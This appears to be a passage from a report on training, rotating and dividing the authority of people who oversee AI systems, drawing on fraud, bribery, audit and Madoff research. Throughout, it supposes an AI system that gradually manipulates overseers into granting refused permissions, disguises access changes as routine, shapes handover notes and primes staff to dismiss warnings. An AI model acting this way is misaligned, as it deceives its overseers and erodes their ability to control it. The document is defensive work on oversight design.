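The message was relevant, since 149 of the 247 cases involved criminals who obtained login details by telephone. But 247 cases are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and many clients may not have read the message. One of the bank's fraud experts also pointed out that it is odd for a bank to tell people not to trust callers from the bank. An organisation would have a similar problem if it let an AI system write the course on how to resist that system.

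The largest body of evidence on employees comes from research on phishing. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health during 2023. Each month for eight months, the hospital system sent every employee a simulated phishing email. Anyone who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an ordinary error message.

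Trained employees clicked on phishing emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, whose click rate averaged about 14% across the ten emails. The topic of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. Employees who had recently taken the compulsory yearly security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

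After the first email, 9.7% of employees had clicked on a link, and by the eighth, 56% had done so at least once. The final figure would have been roughly 65% if everyone had been equally likely to click, so most of the risk was spread across the staff rather than concentrated in a few careless employees. An AI system that repeatedly tried to manipulate its overseers would therefore have a fair chance of succeeding, even with those who had refused it several times.

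The training had little opportunity to work because it reached only people who had just clicked, and more than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed interactive pages were 19% less likely to click later. However, conscientious people may be more likely to finish a lesson and less likely to click anyway, so the lesson itself may explain little of the difference. Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which employees who received training did no better than those who received only an email warning of the consequences of failing again. Much of the benefit of training may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists.

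Training by post had a better result. DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues (2024), in *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization*, randomly assigned the addresses of older mail-fraud victims to one of two sets of educational material or to a control group. The material led to a statistically significant drop in repeat victimization, though the drop may have been small. Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2026), in *Calling all fraud fighters!*, report the same trial, which they ran with US postal inspectors. The recipients had more reason to pay attention than most of Spar Nord's clients, because they had recently lost money and the advice came by post, as the scams had.

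### Does knowing about a scam prevent it?

Campaigners can cite a much more impressive figure from the blog Frank on Fraud, which reports that people who already knew something about a particular scam were 80% less likely to engage with it. The figure probably comes from the survey used in *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019), which covered 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam.

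This correlation could arise even if knowledge gave no protection. People who saw through a scam may have looked it up before reporting it and then misremembered having known about it all along. Those who knew about scams may also have been more careful in general. ThinkAdvisor's *Who Gets Scammed, Who Doesn't?* (2019) reports that 91% of the respondents who encountered a scam on social media engaged with it, while relatively few did so when it came by phone or email. If the best-known scams mostly arrive by phone, people who recognised a scam would have engaged less often for that reason alone. The survey also covered only people who had reported a scam, so it left out those who deleted a message and forgot about it, as well as victims who told nobody.

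Daiku and colleagues cite a Japanese police survey in which 70.7% of scam victims had known about the method used on them, and 67.4% had not considered at the time that it might be a scam. By itself, the first figure doesn't show whether this knowledge protects people, because that depends on how common the knowledge was in the whole population. If 90% of the population knew the method, people who knew it fell for it about a quarter as often as people who didn't. If 60% knew it, they fell for it about 1.6 times as often. The second figure is more informative because it fits the bottled water experiment, in which people had learned a warning but didn't think of it in time.

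Only the trials that assign warnings at random can settle the matter, and their effects are smaller and shorter than the 80% suggests.

### When manipulation is rare

In most tests of scam detection, between a third and two-thirds of the messages are fake. At work, manipulative requests would presumably be rare, and this greatly changes what a flag is worth. Suppose that 1 in 200 interactions with an AI system is manipulative, and that a trained overseer catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. Out of 10,000 interactions, 50 are manipulative and 9,950 are honest. The overseer correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 995, so the share of flags that are correct is

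40 / (40 + 995) ≈ 3.9%.

The table compares this overseer with two others. Training has made one of them more suspicious, by about as much as the advice did in Kenya. The other has learned to recognise honest requests.

| Per 10,000 interactions | Original overseer | More suspicious | Better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative requests caught | 80% | 88% | 80% |
| Honest requests wrongly flagged | 10% | 19% | 2% |
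| Correct flags | 40 | 44 | 40 |
| False positives | 995 | about 1,890 | 199 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 3.9% | 2.3% | 16.7% |

A more suspicious overseer catches four more manipulative requests but wrongly flags about 900 more honest ones. For half of all flags to be correct, an overseer who catches 80% of manipulative requests could wrongly flag only one in 250 honest requests.

Whether a 4% success rate is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If a colleague takes two minutes to look at each flagged request, the original overseer's flags take about 35 hours to review, or 52 minutes for each manipulative request found. That could be worthwhile where one bad approval would expose a hospital's records. But if each flag stopped the system for a day, the arrangement would be unworkable. Overseers would also learn from experience that their suspicions are nearly always wrong,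 and many would probably stop raising them.

The example assumes that a single interaction contains enough evidence for an overseer to catch manipulation 80% of the time, which is unlikely when the manipulation is gradual.

### A training programme for overseers

These trials support some parts of a training programme better than others. In the table, "supported" means that at least one randomised trial on fraud found a benefit. "Plausible" means that the evidence is indirect, comes from a single small trial or covers several methods together. None of the trials involved people who oversee AI systems, so even the supported parts depend on an analogy between fraud and manipulation by AI.

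| Part of the training | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless demonstration that the overseer can be fooled | Plausible | Experiments on persuasion in general found that people had to see their own vulnerability |
| Teaching general tactics | Supported | Burke and colleagues found a large effect on the same day, and a small one at six months with a reminder |
| Practice on a mixture of honest and manipulative requests | Supported | DeLiema and colleagues and Robb and Wendel found better judgement, but *Spot the Scam* found only more caution |
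| Feedback after each practice request | Plausible | The successful training by DeLiema and colleagues included feedback, but did not test it separately |
| Boosters | Supported | Only people who had a reminder still benefited in the study by Burke and colleagues, though recency may explain this |
| Rehearsed refusals | Plausible | AARP found a benefit in its 2003 research on telephone sales |
| Unannounced tests | Plausible | Ho and colleagues could measure how often staff failed, but failing taught them little |
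| Practice against an AI system that invents new tactics | Untested | No trial |

The practice material should include long sequences as well as single requests. For example, trainees could spend an hour going through several months of requests from one system, 40 in all, and decide on each one as it arrives. In some sequences, the requests would add up to a permission the trainee had refused at the start. In others, the system's work would be honest throughout. Without the honest sequences, the training would probably teach people to distrust everything, and the organisation would be unable to tell.

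Nobody has compared different intervals for repeating this kind of training, so the choice is mostly guesswork. In the trial by DeLiema and colleagues, skill at spotting scams had declined after two to three weeks, but in the trial by Burke and colleagues, part of the benefit of a reminder lasted three months. A ten-minute booster every month would be a reasonable start, and the organisation could then adjust the interval based on its own test results.

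A rehearsed refusal is a sentence that the overseer has prepared and practised, such as "I don't approve access changes on the day they arrive." The FTC review reports that in AARP's research, people who had devised their own plan for ending a sales call were less responsive to a later staged call. Telling people to imagine a man in a ski mask at the door whenever the phone rang had no such effect. A rehearsed refusal has an advantage over learning to recognise tactics because the overseer can use it without deciding whether the request is deceptive. It is also easier for someone who likes the system or doesn't want to seem obstructive. But it works only for requests that the overseer could identify in advance, and the overseer might not think to use it if an access change is labelled as routine tidying.

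Unannounced tests are more useful for measuring resistance than for teaching it. UC San Diego Health assured its staff that their results would not affect their employment, and overseers should have the same assurance. The tests also need a fair comparison, because the share of staff who clicked ranged from 2% to 31% depending on the email. An employer could easily mistake an easy test for successful training. Ho and colleagues therefore sent the emails to different groups in different orders and kept an untrained control group. A team of ten overseers is too small for that, but each member could still take the same set of tests in a different order.

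Tests also increase the share of flags that are correct. If the organisation adds 200 test requests to the 10,000 interactions in the earlier example, and the overseer catches 80% of those too, that share rises from 3.9% to 16.7%. The overseer then gets regular confirmation that deceptive requests exist, which may help them keep the warning in mind.

### Tactics that nobody has taught

Fraudsters adapt to public warnings, but slowly enough that consumer agencies can describe most of their tactics. An AI system could vary its approach with every request, and might find methods of persuasion that no swindler has used. Training people to recognize human fraud may then do little to protect them.

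The evidence on whether training carries over to new deceptions is limited but mildly encouraging. In the six-month test by Burke and colleagues, the reminder helped about as much with fraudulent offers that participants had never seen before. Scheibe and colleagues found that a warning about one scam gave some protection against another. But these were all familiar kinds of fraud that made familiar promises. The Center for Retirement Research's *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes* notes that nobody knows whether practice with emails would help against text messages. Going from emails to text messages is a far smaller change than going from a swindler to an AI system.

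Knowing a list of tactics could make an overseer easier to mislead. Someone who has learned to look for urgency, flattery and secrecy may be less careful when a request contains none of them. A system trained on overseers' approvals could learn to avoid the tactics the course covers, which is another reason to keep those approvals out of its training data.

Because of this risk, overseers should spend more of their training on the procedures they will follow than on recognising manipulation. For example, a rule that every change to access rights must wait a day and be reviewed by a second person applies whether the tactic is old or new. The practice requests should also change constantly, for the same reason. An organisation could have an AI model invent new ways of getting a harmless permission approved, test them on volunteers, and use the successful ones in the next booster session. No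 trial has shown that this would prepare people for tactics the model didn't think of. This approach would also produce a detailed record of which tactics work on the organisation's staff, and the organisation would have to keep that record from the AI systems they oversee.

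## Rotating overseers and dividing their authority

Besides training overseers to resist deception, an organisation can limit how long one person deals with an AI system and how much that person can approve alone. Research on consumer fraud barely covers either measure, because consumers have no colleagues to take over their finances or relationships. Banks, customs services and audit firms have tried both, mostly to stop employees from stealing, taking bribes or going easy on a client. Their experience doesn't transfer directly, because a manipulated overseer is usually honest and doesn't know that anything is wrong.

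Rotating overseers could hinder slow manipulation because a system would have less time to build rapport with each overseer and would lose that rapport when the overseer was replaced. A newcomer may also question arrangements that the previous overseer had gradually come to accept.

### Compulsory absence in banks

US bank supervisors expect employees in sensitive posts to stay away from work for at least two consecutive weeks, because most embezzlers have to be constantly present to keep the theft hidden. A clerk who covers a missing sum by moving money between accounts every few days, for example, can't easily do that while on leave. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) covers people who can execute transactions, sign for the bank or access its books, and anyone who can influence them.

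The absence works only if it lasts long enough for pending transactions to clear. The bank must also cut off the employee's remote access and stop colleagues from carrying out the employee's instructions. Most importantly, someone else has to do the employee's daily work.

In the hospital example, the engineer had renewed a temporary password six times by the third month. If she had been away for two weeks, a colleague would probably have handled one of the renewals and might have asked what the password was for. But her absence would have exposed nothing if the requests had waited for her return, or if the colleague had phoned her and she had said to renew it as usual.

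The Federal Reserve's reasoning may apply even better to the AI system, since the system is the party that might be hiding something. An organisation could take it off the job for two weeks and give its work to people or to another developer's model. The replacement might notice a fault that keeps recurring for no good reason, or a task that depends on a permission nobody recorded. This suggestion would expose only deceptions that need regular upkeep. It would miss a permission that the system had obtained but not used.

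ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) has the largest set of figures on such rules, covering 2,402 cases of people defrauding their employers. Where the employer had job rotation or mandatory vacations, the median loss was $65,000 and the median fraud lasted 8 months, compared with $128,000 and 12 months where it had neither. Only 27% of the organisations had such a rule.

These are correlations, and rotation probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Organisations that rotate their staff probably have better controls in general, and all 18 controls in the survey were associated with lower losses. A code of conduct was associated with a 50% lower median loss, about the same as rotation, but a code is unlikely to halve losses by itself. Every organisation in the data had suffered a fraud, so the figures can't show whether rotation prevents fraud.

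Losses also rose with the fraudster's time at the organisation, from a median of $50,000 in the first year to $200,000 after more than ten years. Long service may give people more opportunity for fraud, but it also brings promotion and access to larger sums. ACFE lists refusing to take vacations ($250,000) and being unusually close to a supplier or customer ($300,000) among the behavioural warning signs with the highest median losses. An overseer who never lets anyone else handle a system's requests may just be conscientious, but a colleague should still take over for a while.

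### Bribery and the counterpart who stays

Researchers have tested rotation against bribery in experiments, which provide better evidence that rotation causes the improvement. In *Staff Rotation* (Abbink 1999), a working paper that led to a 2004 journal article, participants played firms and public officials for 30 rounds. The firm could offer the official up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, and the official received triple the amount of any offer they accepted. The official then chose between an honest option, which gave the firm and the official 36 talers each, and one that gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 from each of the 16 other participants. Each accepted offer also carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose everything they had earned.

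When the same firm and official played together throughout, firms offered an average of 2.93 talers per round and officials chose the harmful option 43.3% of the time. When the software matched players at random in every round, these figures fell to 1.65 talers and 14.3%. Officials who received a bribe also returned the favour less often. Abbink took the results for fixed pairs from an earlier experiment with the same game, so he did not assign people to the two arrangements at random. The game also left out the drawbacks of rotation, and no real office could change partners so often.

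Much of this effect would probably not carry over to overseers. Bribed officials return favours partly in the hope of another bribe, which rotation removes, but a deceived overseer isn't expecting a reward. A new overseer's reactions would still be harder for the system to predict, but that might not stop it from trying to deceive them. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) reports a later experiment in which rotation made officials accept fewer bribes but didn't reduce the share of firms that offered them.

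There is little evidence from real offices. *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review by the anti-corruption centre U4, describes how Moldova moved 168 customs staff in the second half of 2002. After 80% of the staff at one office had changed, the office reportedly collected more revenue in a week than in the previous month. The customs administration reported this success itself, and one week may not be typical. In Serbia, corrupt networks adapted quickly when officials moved to new border crossings.

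The review also covers a mathematical model by Bayar with a closer parallel to AI. In the model, rotation makes it too expensive for each client to befriend every new official. An intermediary who never moves can befriend them instead and sell the connection to many clients, and under some conditions corruption then increases. Similarly, an AI system that stays in place while its overseers change can reuse what it learns about persuading newcomers on each person who takes the post.

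Prison officers also oversee people who stay while the staff change. A prisoner who wants an officer to smuggle in a telephone can begin by asking for a small favour that breaks the rules, such as posting a letter, and later threaten to report the officer for it. Moving the officer to another wing weakens that threat, but the prisoner still knows how to get the first favour from the next officer. Someone overseeing an AI system who has approved something improper could feel similar pressure even if the system makes no threat.

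Rotation also depends on keeping the schedule secret from the people it is meant to thwart. An official in Mexico's customs administration sold a secret rotation schedule to criminal groups, according to U4. An AI system with access to the staff calendar could read the schedule there.

### What happens when auditors change

Auditors resemble overseers more closely than bribed officials do. They check the same client's work year after year, get to know the people who produce it, and may grow less critical without any dishonest intent. Many countries therefore require the partner in charge of an audit to step aside after a set number of years.

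The largest US study of rotating audit partners found little benefit. Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz used regulators' data on 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms, including 2,385 mandatory partner changes between 2008 and 2014 (CPA Practice Advisor, 2020). Audit quality didn't decline the longer a partner stayed with a client, and there was little sign that a new partner brought a fresh look. Audits did take more hours after a change. Partners had to leave after five years, so the study can't show the effects of much longer tenures. Audit firms also tried to ease the transition, for example by having successors shadow departing partners, which may have passed on the old partners' assumptions as well as their knowledge.

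The accountants' association ACCA (2018) describes another study, which found that new partners made more adjustments to clients' accounts in their first year. They didn't reverse adjustments from their predecessor's final year, so the extra adjustments apparently reflected more than a disagreement between two partners. The studies use different measures, and an extra adjustment doesn't necessarily mean the whole audit was better. Together they suggest that a newcomer sometimes notices more, but that an organisation can't rely on this happening.

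The timing of changes also seems to matter. *The Effects of Staggered and Simultaneous Audit Partner Rotations on Audit Quality* (2025) examines audits signed by two partners. Replacing both at once was associated with lower audit quality than replacing neither, while replacing one at a time was associated with consistently higher quality than replacing both. The differences appeared mostly in the first year. A team overseeing an AI system should likewise always include someone who remembers what the system was allowed to do last year.

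Very short postings also give overseers less reason to study a system closely. In Italy, audit firms have to leave a client after nine years and individual partners after seven, so a partner who takes over after the seventh year gets only two. *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* (2026) predicts that partners with less time left will put less effort into learning about the client. An overseer who will leave in six weeks has even less reason to make that effort.

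### Five inquiries into Madoff

Between 1992 and 2008, the SEC received six substantial complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment business. It opened two investigations and three examinations, none of which uncovered the Ponzi scheme. The agency's inspector general, David Kotz, interviewed or took testimony from 122 people and searched about 3.7 million emails to find out why. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), presented to the Senate, describes professional overseers who were deceived repeatedly. Kotz found no evidence that an improper connection to Madoff influenced anyone's work, so the case is a better guide to honest overseers than the bribery experiments.

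The simplest check was to ask an independent party whether Madoff's trades existed. In 1992, examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which keeps central records of US securities, but they got them from Madoff, not the company. In a later examination, staff drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for trading data but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review. In another, a financial institution replied that Madoff's account showed no activity for the period in question. The assistant director who received the reply did nothing, and the examiners testified that they never saw it.

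Madoff expected the truth to come out when he gave examiners his account number at the clearing house. InvestmentNews' *SEC’s left hand doesn’t know what its right hand is doing* reports that he later told Kotz, "I thought it was the end game, over," but the examiners never called the clearing house.

In 2004 and 2005, two SEC offices examined Madoff at the same time without knowing about each other. One team found out about the other when Madoff said he had already given the information it wanted to the other team. Both teams were relatively inexperienced, and both concentrated on whether he was trading ahead of his clients' orders, a different offence from his Ponzi scheme. When they caught him in contradictions, they either dropped the matter or asked him to explain and accepted answers that seemed implausible.

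Madoff also tried to influence the examiners personally. According to a summary by the law firm Cooley, he told them stories, dropped names and became very agitated when they asked for documents he didn't want to provide. Kotz told senators that junior and mid-level investigators had been "too trusting" and had received too little support from their supervisors, as The Washington Times (2009) reported. In the Senate Banking Committee's hearing record, *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), Senator Richard Shelby added that one group of staff would quickly dismiss a tip that another had found credible.

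Kotz wrote with hindsight, and many professional investors trusted Madoff too. But several private firms, without any power to demand documents, looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest. People with the right experience could therefore see the signs at the time.

The Madoff case is evidence against relying on rotation alone. Over 16 years, the SEC assigned new staff to examine Madoff several times, but they often lacked experience, didn't know what other teams had found and depended on Madoff for their facts. Their failures helped him, because he could tell hesitant investors that the SEC had already examined his business. An AI system could similarly gain trust by passing several reviews that never tested whether it would misuse its access.

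### How long an overseer should stay

In the European border agencies that U4 describes, officials most commonly rotate every five years. Winning someone's trust took a week in the texting experiment by Gressel and colleagues and several months in many romance-baiting scams, so five years is far too long to stop an AI system from doing the same. But rotating overseers every week would leave nobody who understood the system.

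Suppose a new overseer needs 4 weeks to learn the job and starts to trust the system too much after 12 weeks. The overseer is then both competent and suitably critical for at most 8 weeks. The table shows how an overseer's time would divide at different rotation intervals.

| Time in the post | Still learning | Competent and critical | Too trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 67% | 33% | 0% |
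| 12 weeks | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| 26 weeks | 15% | 31% | 54% |
| 1 year | 8% | 15% | 77% |
| 5 years | 2% | 3% | 95% |

The numbers are invented, and overseers become too trusting gradually, but the example shows why the best rotation interval depends on the job. A new engineer might need six months to understand a hospital's scheduling software, for instance. If overseers take longer to learn a system than to trust it too much, no interval gives the organisation an overseer who is both competent and critical.

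One way around this is to keep the same overseers but assign requests to them at random. U4 describes customs services that randomise which official inspects which shipment. If ten overseers share a system's requests this way, each handles about a tenth of them, so any rapport should take roughly ten times as long to develop. Everyone also stays in practice. But each overseer sees only about a tenth of the requests. With ten engineers at the hospital, the one who refused the permission in the first week would have had only a 10% chance of receiving the final request, so the others would have needed to see that refusal.

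### Memory, handover notes and precedents

When low-level workers in a scam compound hand a target to a senior specialist, the target keeps talking to the same invented character, so the relationship doesn't start over. The interviews by Gressel and colleagues don't show how often these handovers fail, but the compounds schedule their largest thefts after them, so they evidently expect the target's trust to survive.

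The AI agent in the texting experiment kept a relationship going in a similar way. Each morning, the software gave the language model a summary of every previous day's chat and the last 20 messages, which was enough for it to carry on as the same attentive friend. Replacing an AI system with a new copy would therefore change little if the copy receives the old one's notes about its overseers.

Rotating the overseers can fail for the same reason. If the system remembers which explanations satisfied the last five people, it has an advantage with the sixth. Deleting all its memories would make it worse at its job, so an organisation could let it keep technical notes on the software and delete its notes on people. That separation won't be perfect. A record that the hospital approved an access change "after a short explanation of the backup fault" is a technical note, but it also shows what persuaded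 someone.

Handover notes can pass on misplaced trust even more easily. Suppose the hospital had replaced its engineer at the end of the third month and asked the AI system, which had the most information about the work, to brief her successor. The system could have accurately described the password as a standing arrangement that the hospital had renewed six times. The successor would probably have accepted this as normal and might never have heard about the refusal in the first week. Rotation would then have helped the system by removing the only person who remembered refusing.

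The departing overseer should write the handover, or a colleague should compile it from the original records. It should begin with what people refused and why, since a list of current permissions doesn't show those decisions. Temporary permissions could also expire whenever the overseer changes, so that the newcomer has to decide whether each one is needed now. Reviewing 40 permissions at five minutes each would take a little over three hours.

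Newcomers should also get some facts without going through the AI system, for example by fetching test results directly from the machine that ran the tests, which is the equivalent of calling the clearing house.

### Requiring a second approver

A second approver divides authority instead of limiting its duration. If each of two people has a 16.4% chance of accepting a manipulative request, the compliance rate in the mock scam by Yu and colleagues, and they decide independently, both accept it with a chance of

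0.164 × 0.164 ≈ 2.7%.

A system that kept trying would reach a 50% chance of success after about four requests to a single approver, but only after about 26 requests to a pair. Most of those 26 would end in a refusal, which gives the organisation many more opportunities to notice the attempts.

The arrangement is especially protective when one overseer is unusually susceptible. In the earlier example of a team with nine overseers at 1% and one at 50%, a system that had identified the weakest member could succeed half the time with a single request. If it also had to persuade one of the others, its chance would fall to 0.5%.

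Much of this gain disappears if the second approver knows what the first decided. Suppose seeing a colleague's approval raises the second approver's chance of accepting from 16.4% to 60%. The chance that both accept is then 9.8%. The second approver may assume that the first checked the details, while the first may be less careful because someone else will look.

A shared weakness has much the same effect even if the approvers never speak. Suppose that one in ten manipulative requests comes with an explanation so convincing that 90% of overseers accept it, while only 8.2% accept each of the others. The average is still 16.4%, but both approvers now accept

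0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.082² ≈ 8.7%

of the requests. If the system learns which explanations work and uses only those, both accept 81% of the time. The two SEC teams of 2004 and 2005 had a shared weakness of this kind. They worked separately, but they had similar experience and looked for the same wrong offence, so the second examination added little protection.

Dividing authority also fails when people cooperate in the deception. In ACFE's data, the median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator and $324,000 with three or more, although large frauds may need more people. An AI system can get around divided authority without an accomplice by giving two honest people the same false explanation.

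The second approver should therefore decide before seeing the first decision, and should work from the original records instead of the system's summary. Giving the two approvers different questions also helps. One could judge whether the proposed change would fix the fault, and the other whether the system needs the extra access. The organisation should choose the second approver at random, so that the system can't look for a favourable pair. These steps take time, so they make most sense for requests that widen access, switch off a check or can't easily be undone.

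An organisation can measure how independent its two approvers are by sending both the same 200 harmless test requests. If each accepts 16.4% of them (about 33) and their decisions are independent, both should accept about 5 of the same requests. If they accept nearly the same 33, the second approval adds almost no protection, and the organisation should look for an approver with different training or different information.

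## Detecting manipulation that builds up slowly

People seldom report a long fraud while it is happening, because they don't know they are being defrauded. In January 2024 the FBI therefore started Operation Level Up, which looks for people who are paying into fake cryptocurrency investments and warns them. By the end of June 2025, agents had notified 6,475 people, 77% of whom didn't know they were victims, according to the law firm Orrick (2025). The share has hardly changed. It was about 76% for the first 4,300 people, according to Nextgov's *FBI notified over 4,300 victims of ‘pig butchering’ crypto scams* (2025), and 78% for the 3,780 people notified in 2025, according to the FBI.

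By April 2026, Level Up had notified almost 9,000 people and saved them an estimated $562 million, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026). In November, the Justice Department (2026) reported that Operation Blackout, the FBI's campaign against scam centres, had warned more than 11,000 Americans and prevented more than $690 million in losses. Both totals work out at about $62,000 to $63,000 per person, so the newer one probably includes Level Up, though the department doesn't mention it by name. The savings depend on a guess about how much more each victim would have paid. Some cases need little guesswork, such as that of a man whom agents stopped from cashing out $750,000 of his retirement savings.

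More than 23% of victims may eventually detect a fraud themselves, because the 77% applies only to the people agents found. Suppose 1,000 people have paid into a fake platform, and 800 of them have since realised it was fake and stopped. If agents look for people who paid recently, they might find the 200 who still believe in it and 60 who stopped in the past few weeks. Of these 260 people, 77% are unaware of the fraud, even though 80% of all the victims detected it themselves. The figure still shows that an outsider can often recognise a fraud while the victim believes in it.

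### Following the money instead of the conversation

Agents in Level Up work from complaints to the FBI, presumably by looking for other people who paid the accounts that earlier victims reported. They don't need to read the scammer's conversation with the victim.

Western Australia had already tried something similar by post. In Project Sunbird, the state's police search financial records for residents who send money to Nigeria, Ghana, Benin, Togo or Sierra Leone, and identify probable fraud victims among them. The consumer protection agency then writes to warn the household that someone there may be the target of a scam. Anyone who keeps sending money gets a more detailed letter addressed to them personally.

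The criminologist Cassandra Cross described the first results in The Conversation. The project sent 1,969 first letters between March 2013 and July 2014. About 66% of the recipients sent no money to the five countries in the next three months, and another 14% sent less than before. Among those who kept sending money and received a second letter, 44% stopped and 33% sent less.

Some people who stopped paying after a warning letter later started again. According to WA ScamNet's *2015 Scams Review*, 78% of people who received a first letter in 2014–15 stopped paying for three months, but only 72% were still not paying when the agency checked later. After the second letter, the share fell from 62% to 50%. About one in 13 of those who stopped after the first letter went back to paying, as did about one in five who stopped after the second. One warning is evidently not enough for everyone, and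 someone has to keep watching the payments afterward.

The programme had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many people would have stopped sending money anyway because they ran out of it or saw through the story. If 30% would have stopped within three months without a letter, the first letters stopped only another 36%. Cross points out that some victims may have sent their money to a sixth country. A letter from the police could also have frightened a few people out of supporting their relatives.

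Reported losses to relationship scams in the state fell by 55% in 2015, and the agency gives Sunbird some of the credit. But losses to phishing and other technology scams, which the letters didn't target, fell by 58%.

Other programmes had similar results. Australia's competition regulator sent 1,500 letters to people in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory, and about 60% of the recipients stopped sending money for at least six weeks, according to Computerworld's *ACCC intervenes to stop scam victims sending money overseas*. Cross's *Using financial intelligence to target online fraud victimisation* (2016) examined three of these Australian programmes and supported the approach, though based on early results. The Singapore Police Force (2024) and six banks used automated searches to find more than 9,810 possible victims in two months and texted them. They say this disrupted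 more than 2,805 scams, or about 29 for every 100 people contacted. The other recipients may have ignored the message or never been victims.

An organisation that runs an AI system can likewise track what the system has gained as well as what it has said. In the hospital example, the engineer approved a change that was labelled as routine tidying but included a permission she had refused five months earlier. A simple program that compared every new permission with every past refusal would have caught this, whatever the system called the change. It would have missed a different permission that gave the same access, so someone who understands the software would also need to review the full list of permissions occasionally.

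The closest fraud to this situation is *approval phishing*, in which criminals trick people into granting access to their cryptocurrency wallets. Victims may lose nothing on the day they grant access. According to the National Crime Agency's *Fraudsters targeting cryptocurrency stopped and $12 million frozen in NCA-led Operation Atlantic* (2026), an international operation in March 2026 identified 20,000 people who had lost cryptocurrency in this way or were at risk of losing it. Granting access leaves a record, so investigators have a chance to find it before anyone misuses the access.

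### Warnings and delays at the moment of decision

Many banks and websites show a warning just before a customer does something risky. This timing avoids the main weakness of training, which is that people forget it, but the warning has to work on someone who may already be convinced.

A warning also has to work on someone who has seen it before. People pay less attention to a warning each time it appears without consequences, which psychologists call *habituation*. If a box saying "Check that this request is genuine" appeared on every request from an AI system, an overseer who handled 25 requests a day would see it more than 500 times a month, and almost all of those requests would be genuine. The box would be more useful if it appeared only on requests that widen access or repeat a request an overseer has refused.

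A specific warning should also be harder to dismiss than a general one, because it gives the reader a fact to check. For the hospital engineer, "You refused this permission on 3 March" would be more informative than "Beware of manipulation". We can't tell from the Western Australian letters whether specific wording works better. Fewer people stopped paying after the second, more detailed letter, but it went only to people who had kept paying after the first. To find out, the state would have had to send each person one of the two versions at random.

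Scammers can prepare their targets for a warning. A scammer on the phone with a victim can predict what the bank clerk will ask and tell the victim how to answer, and a correct prediction makes the scammer seem better informed. An AI system could do the same by saying that the access tool always shows a security message at this point and that the message doesn't apply here. An honest system might say that too, and might be right, so the organisation could forbid its systems to comment on warnings at all. Any such remark would then be a clear breach.

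Fraudsters also imitate the people who give warnings. *The FBI warns that scammers are impersonating its agents to rob victims* (Komando, 2026) describes a July 2026 FBI alert about AI-generated videos of senior FBI officials and copies of the bureau's complaint website, all aimed at people who had already lost money. Warnings to overseers should therefore come through a channel that the AI system can't write to.

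Unlike a warning, a delay doesn't depend on the target paying attention. But someone who is calm and convinced will probably approve the same request tomorrow, so the main benefit of a delay is that it gives someone else a chance to step in.

Reporting fraud quickly can save much of the stolen money. When a victim reports a fraudulent transfer soon enough, the FBI asks the banks involved to freeze the money before the criminals move it on. In 2025 it did so in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. These were favourable cases, because the victim had noticed in time and could say where the money went. The $1.16 billion was equal to only about 6% of all losses reported to the FBI that year.

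One of these cases shows why an outsider also needs records of other cases. In March 2025 an elderly home buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to the wrong account after an email that seemed to come from the title company handling the sale. The account's owner was the victim of another scam and had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The FBI had the account frozen. In April a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Seen alone, that payment might have looked like an ordinary bill, but because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank contacted the bank in Oregon, which recalled the transfer.

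If changes to access rights have to wait a day, a colleague could use that time to review the AI system's earlier requests to everyone on the team. A second approver who sees only today's request is no better placed than the first to detect manipulation that has built up over many requests.

For people who still don't believe the letters, Western Australia's consumer protection staff and detectives hold one-to-one meetings that WA ScamNet calls "proof it's a scam" sessions. More than 150 of the first 1,965 or so recipients got in touch, and they had lost nearly A$9.5 million between them, but more than 90% of recipients didn't reply. Many victims reject help even when it comes with proof, so an organisation should arrange a meeting with a warned overseer rather than rely on them to ask for one.

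### Why reading messages one at a time fails

Software that scans messages for harmful content almost completely misses manipulation that builds up slowly. Gressel and colleagues tested three content filters: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. They couldn't ethically send real victims' conversations to these companies, so they had a language model write 250 romance-baiting conversations. Each covered seven days, with 30 to 50 messages a day. Three experts on these scams checked a random 40% of the conversations for realism.

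The filters read each message separately, and a conversation counted as flagged if any message in it set off the filter. For comparison, the researchers also tested conversations from tax scams, in which someone demanded money with threats, and shopping scams, in which a supposed customer claimed to have overpaid and wanted a refund.

| Share of conversations flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Google Perspective |
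|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shopping scams | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting scams | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary conversations | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The 18.8% figure is misleading. Gressel and colleagues reviewed the romance-baiting conversations that the filters had flagged and found that every flag was a mistake, so the filters had detected none of the 250 scams. In one conversation, the scammer wrote that he was rooting for the other person's awkwardness, and the filter classified this as harassment.

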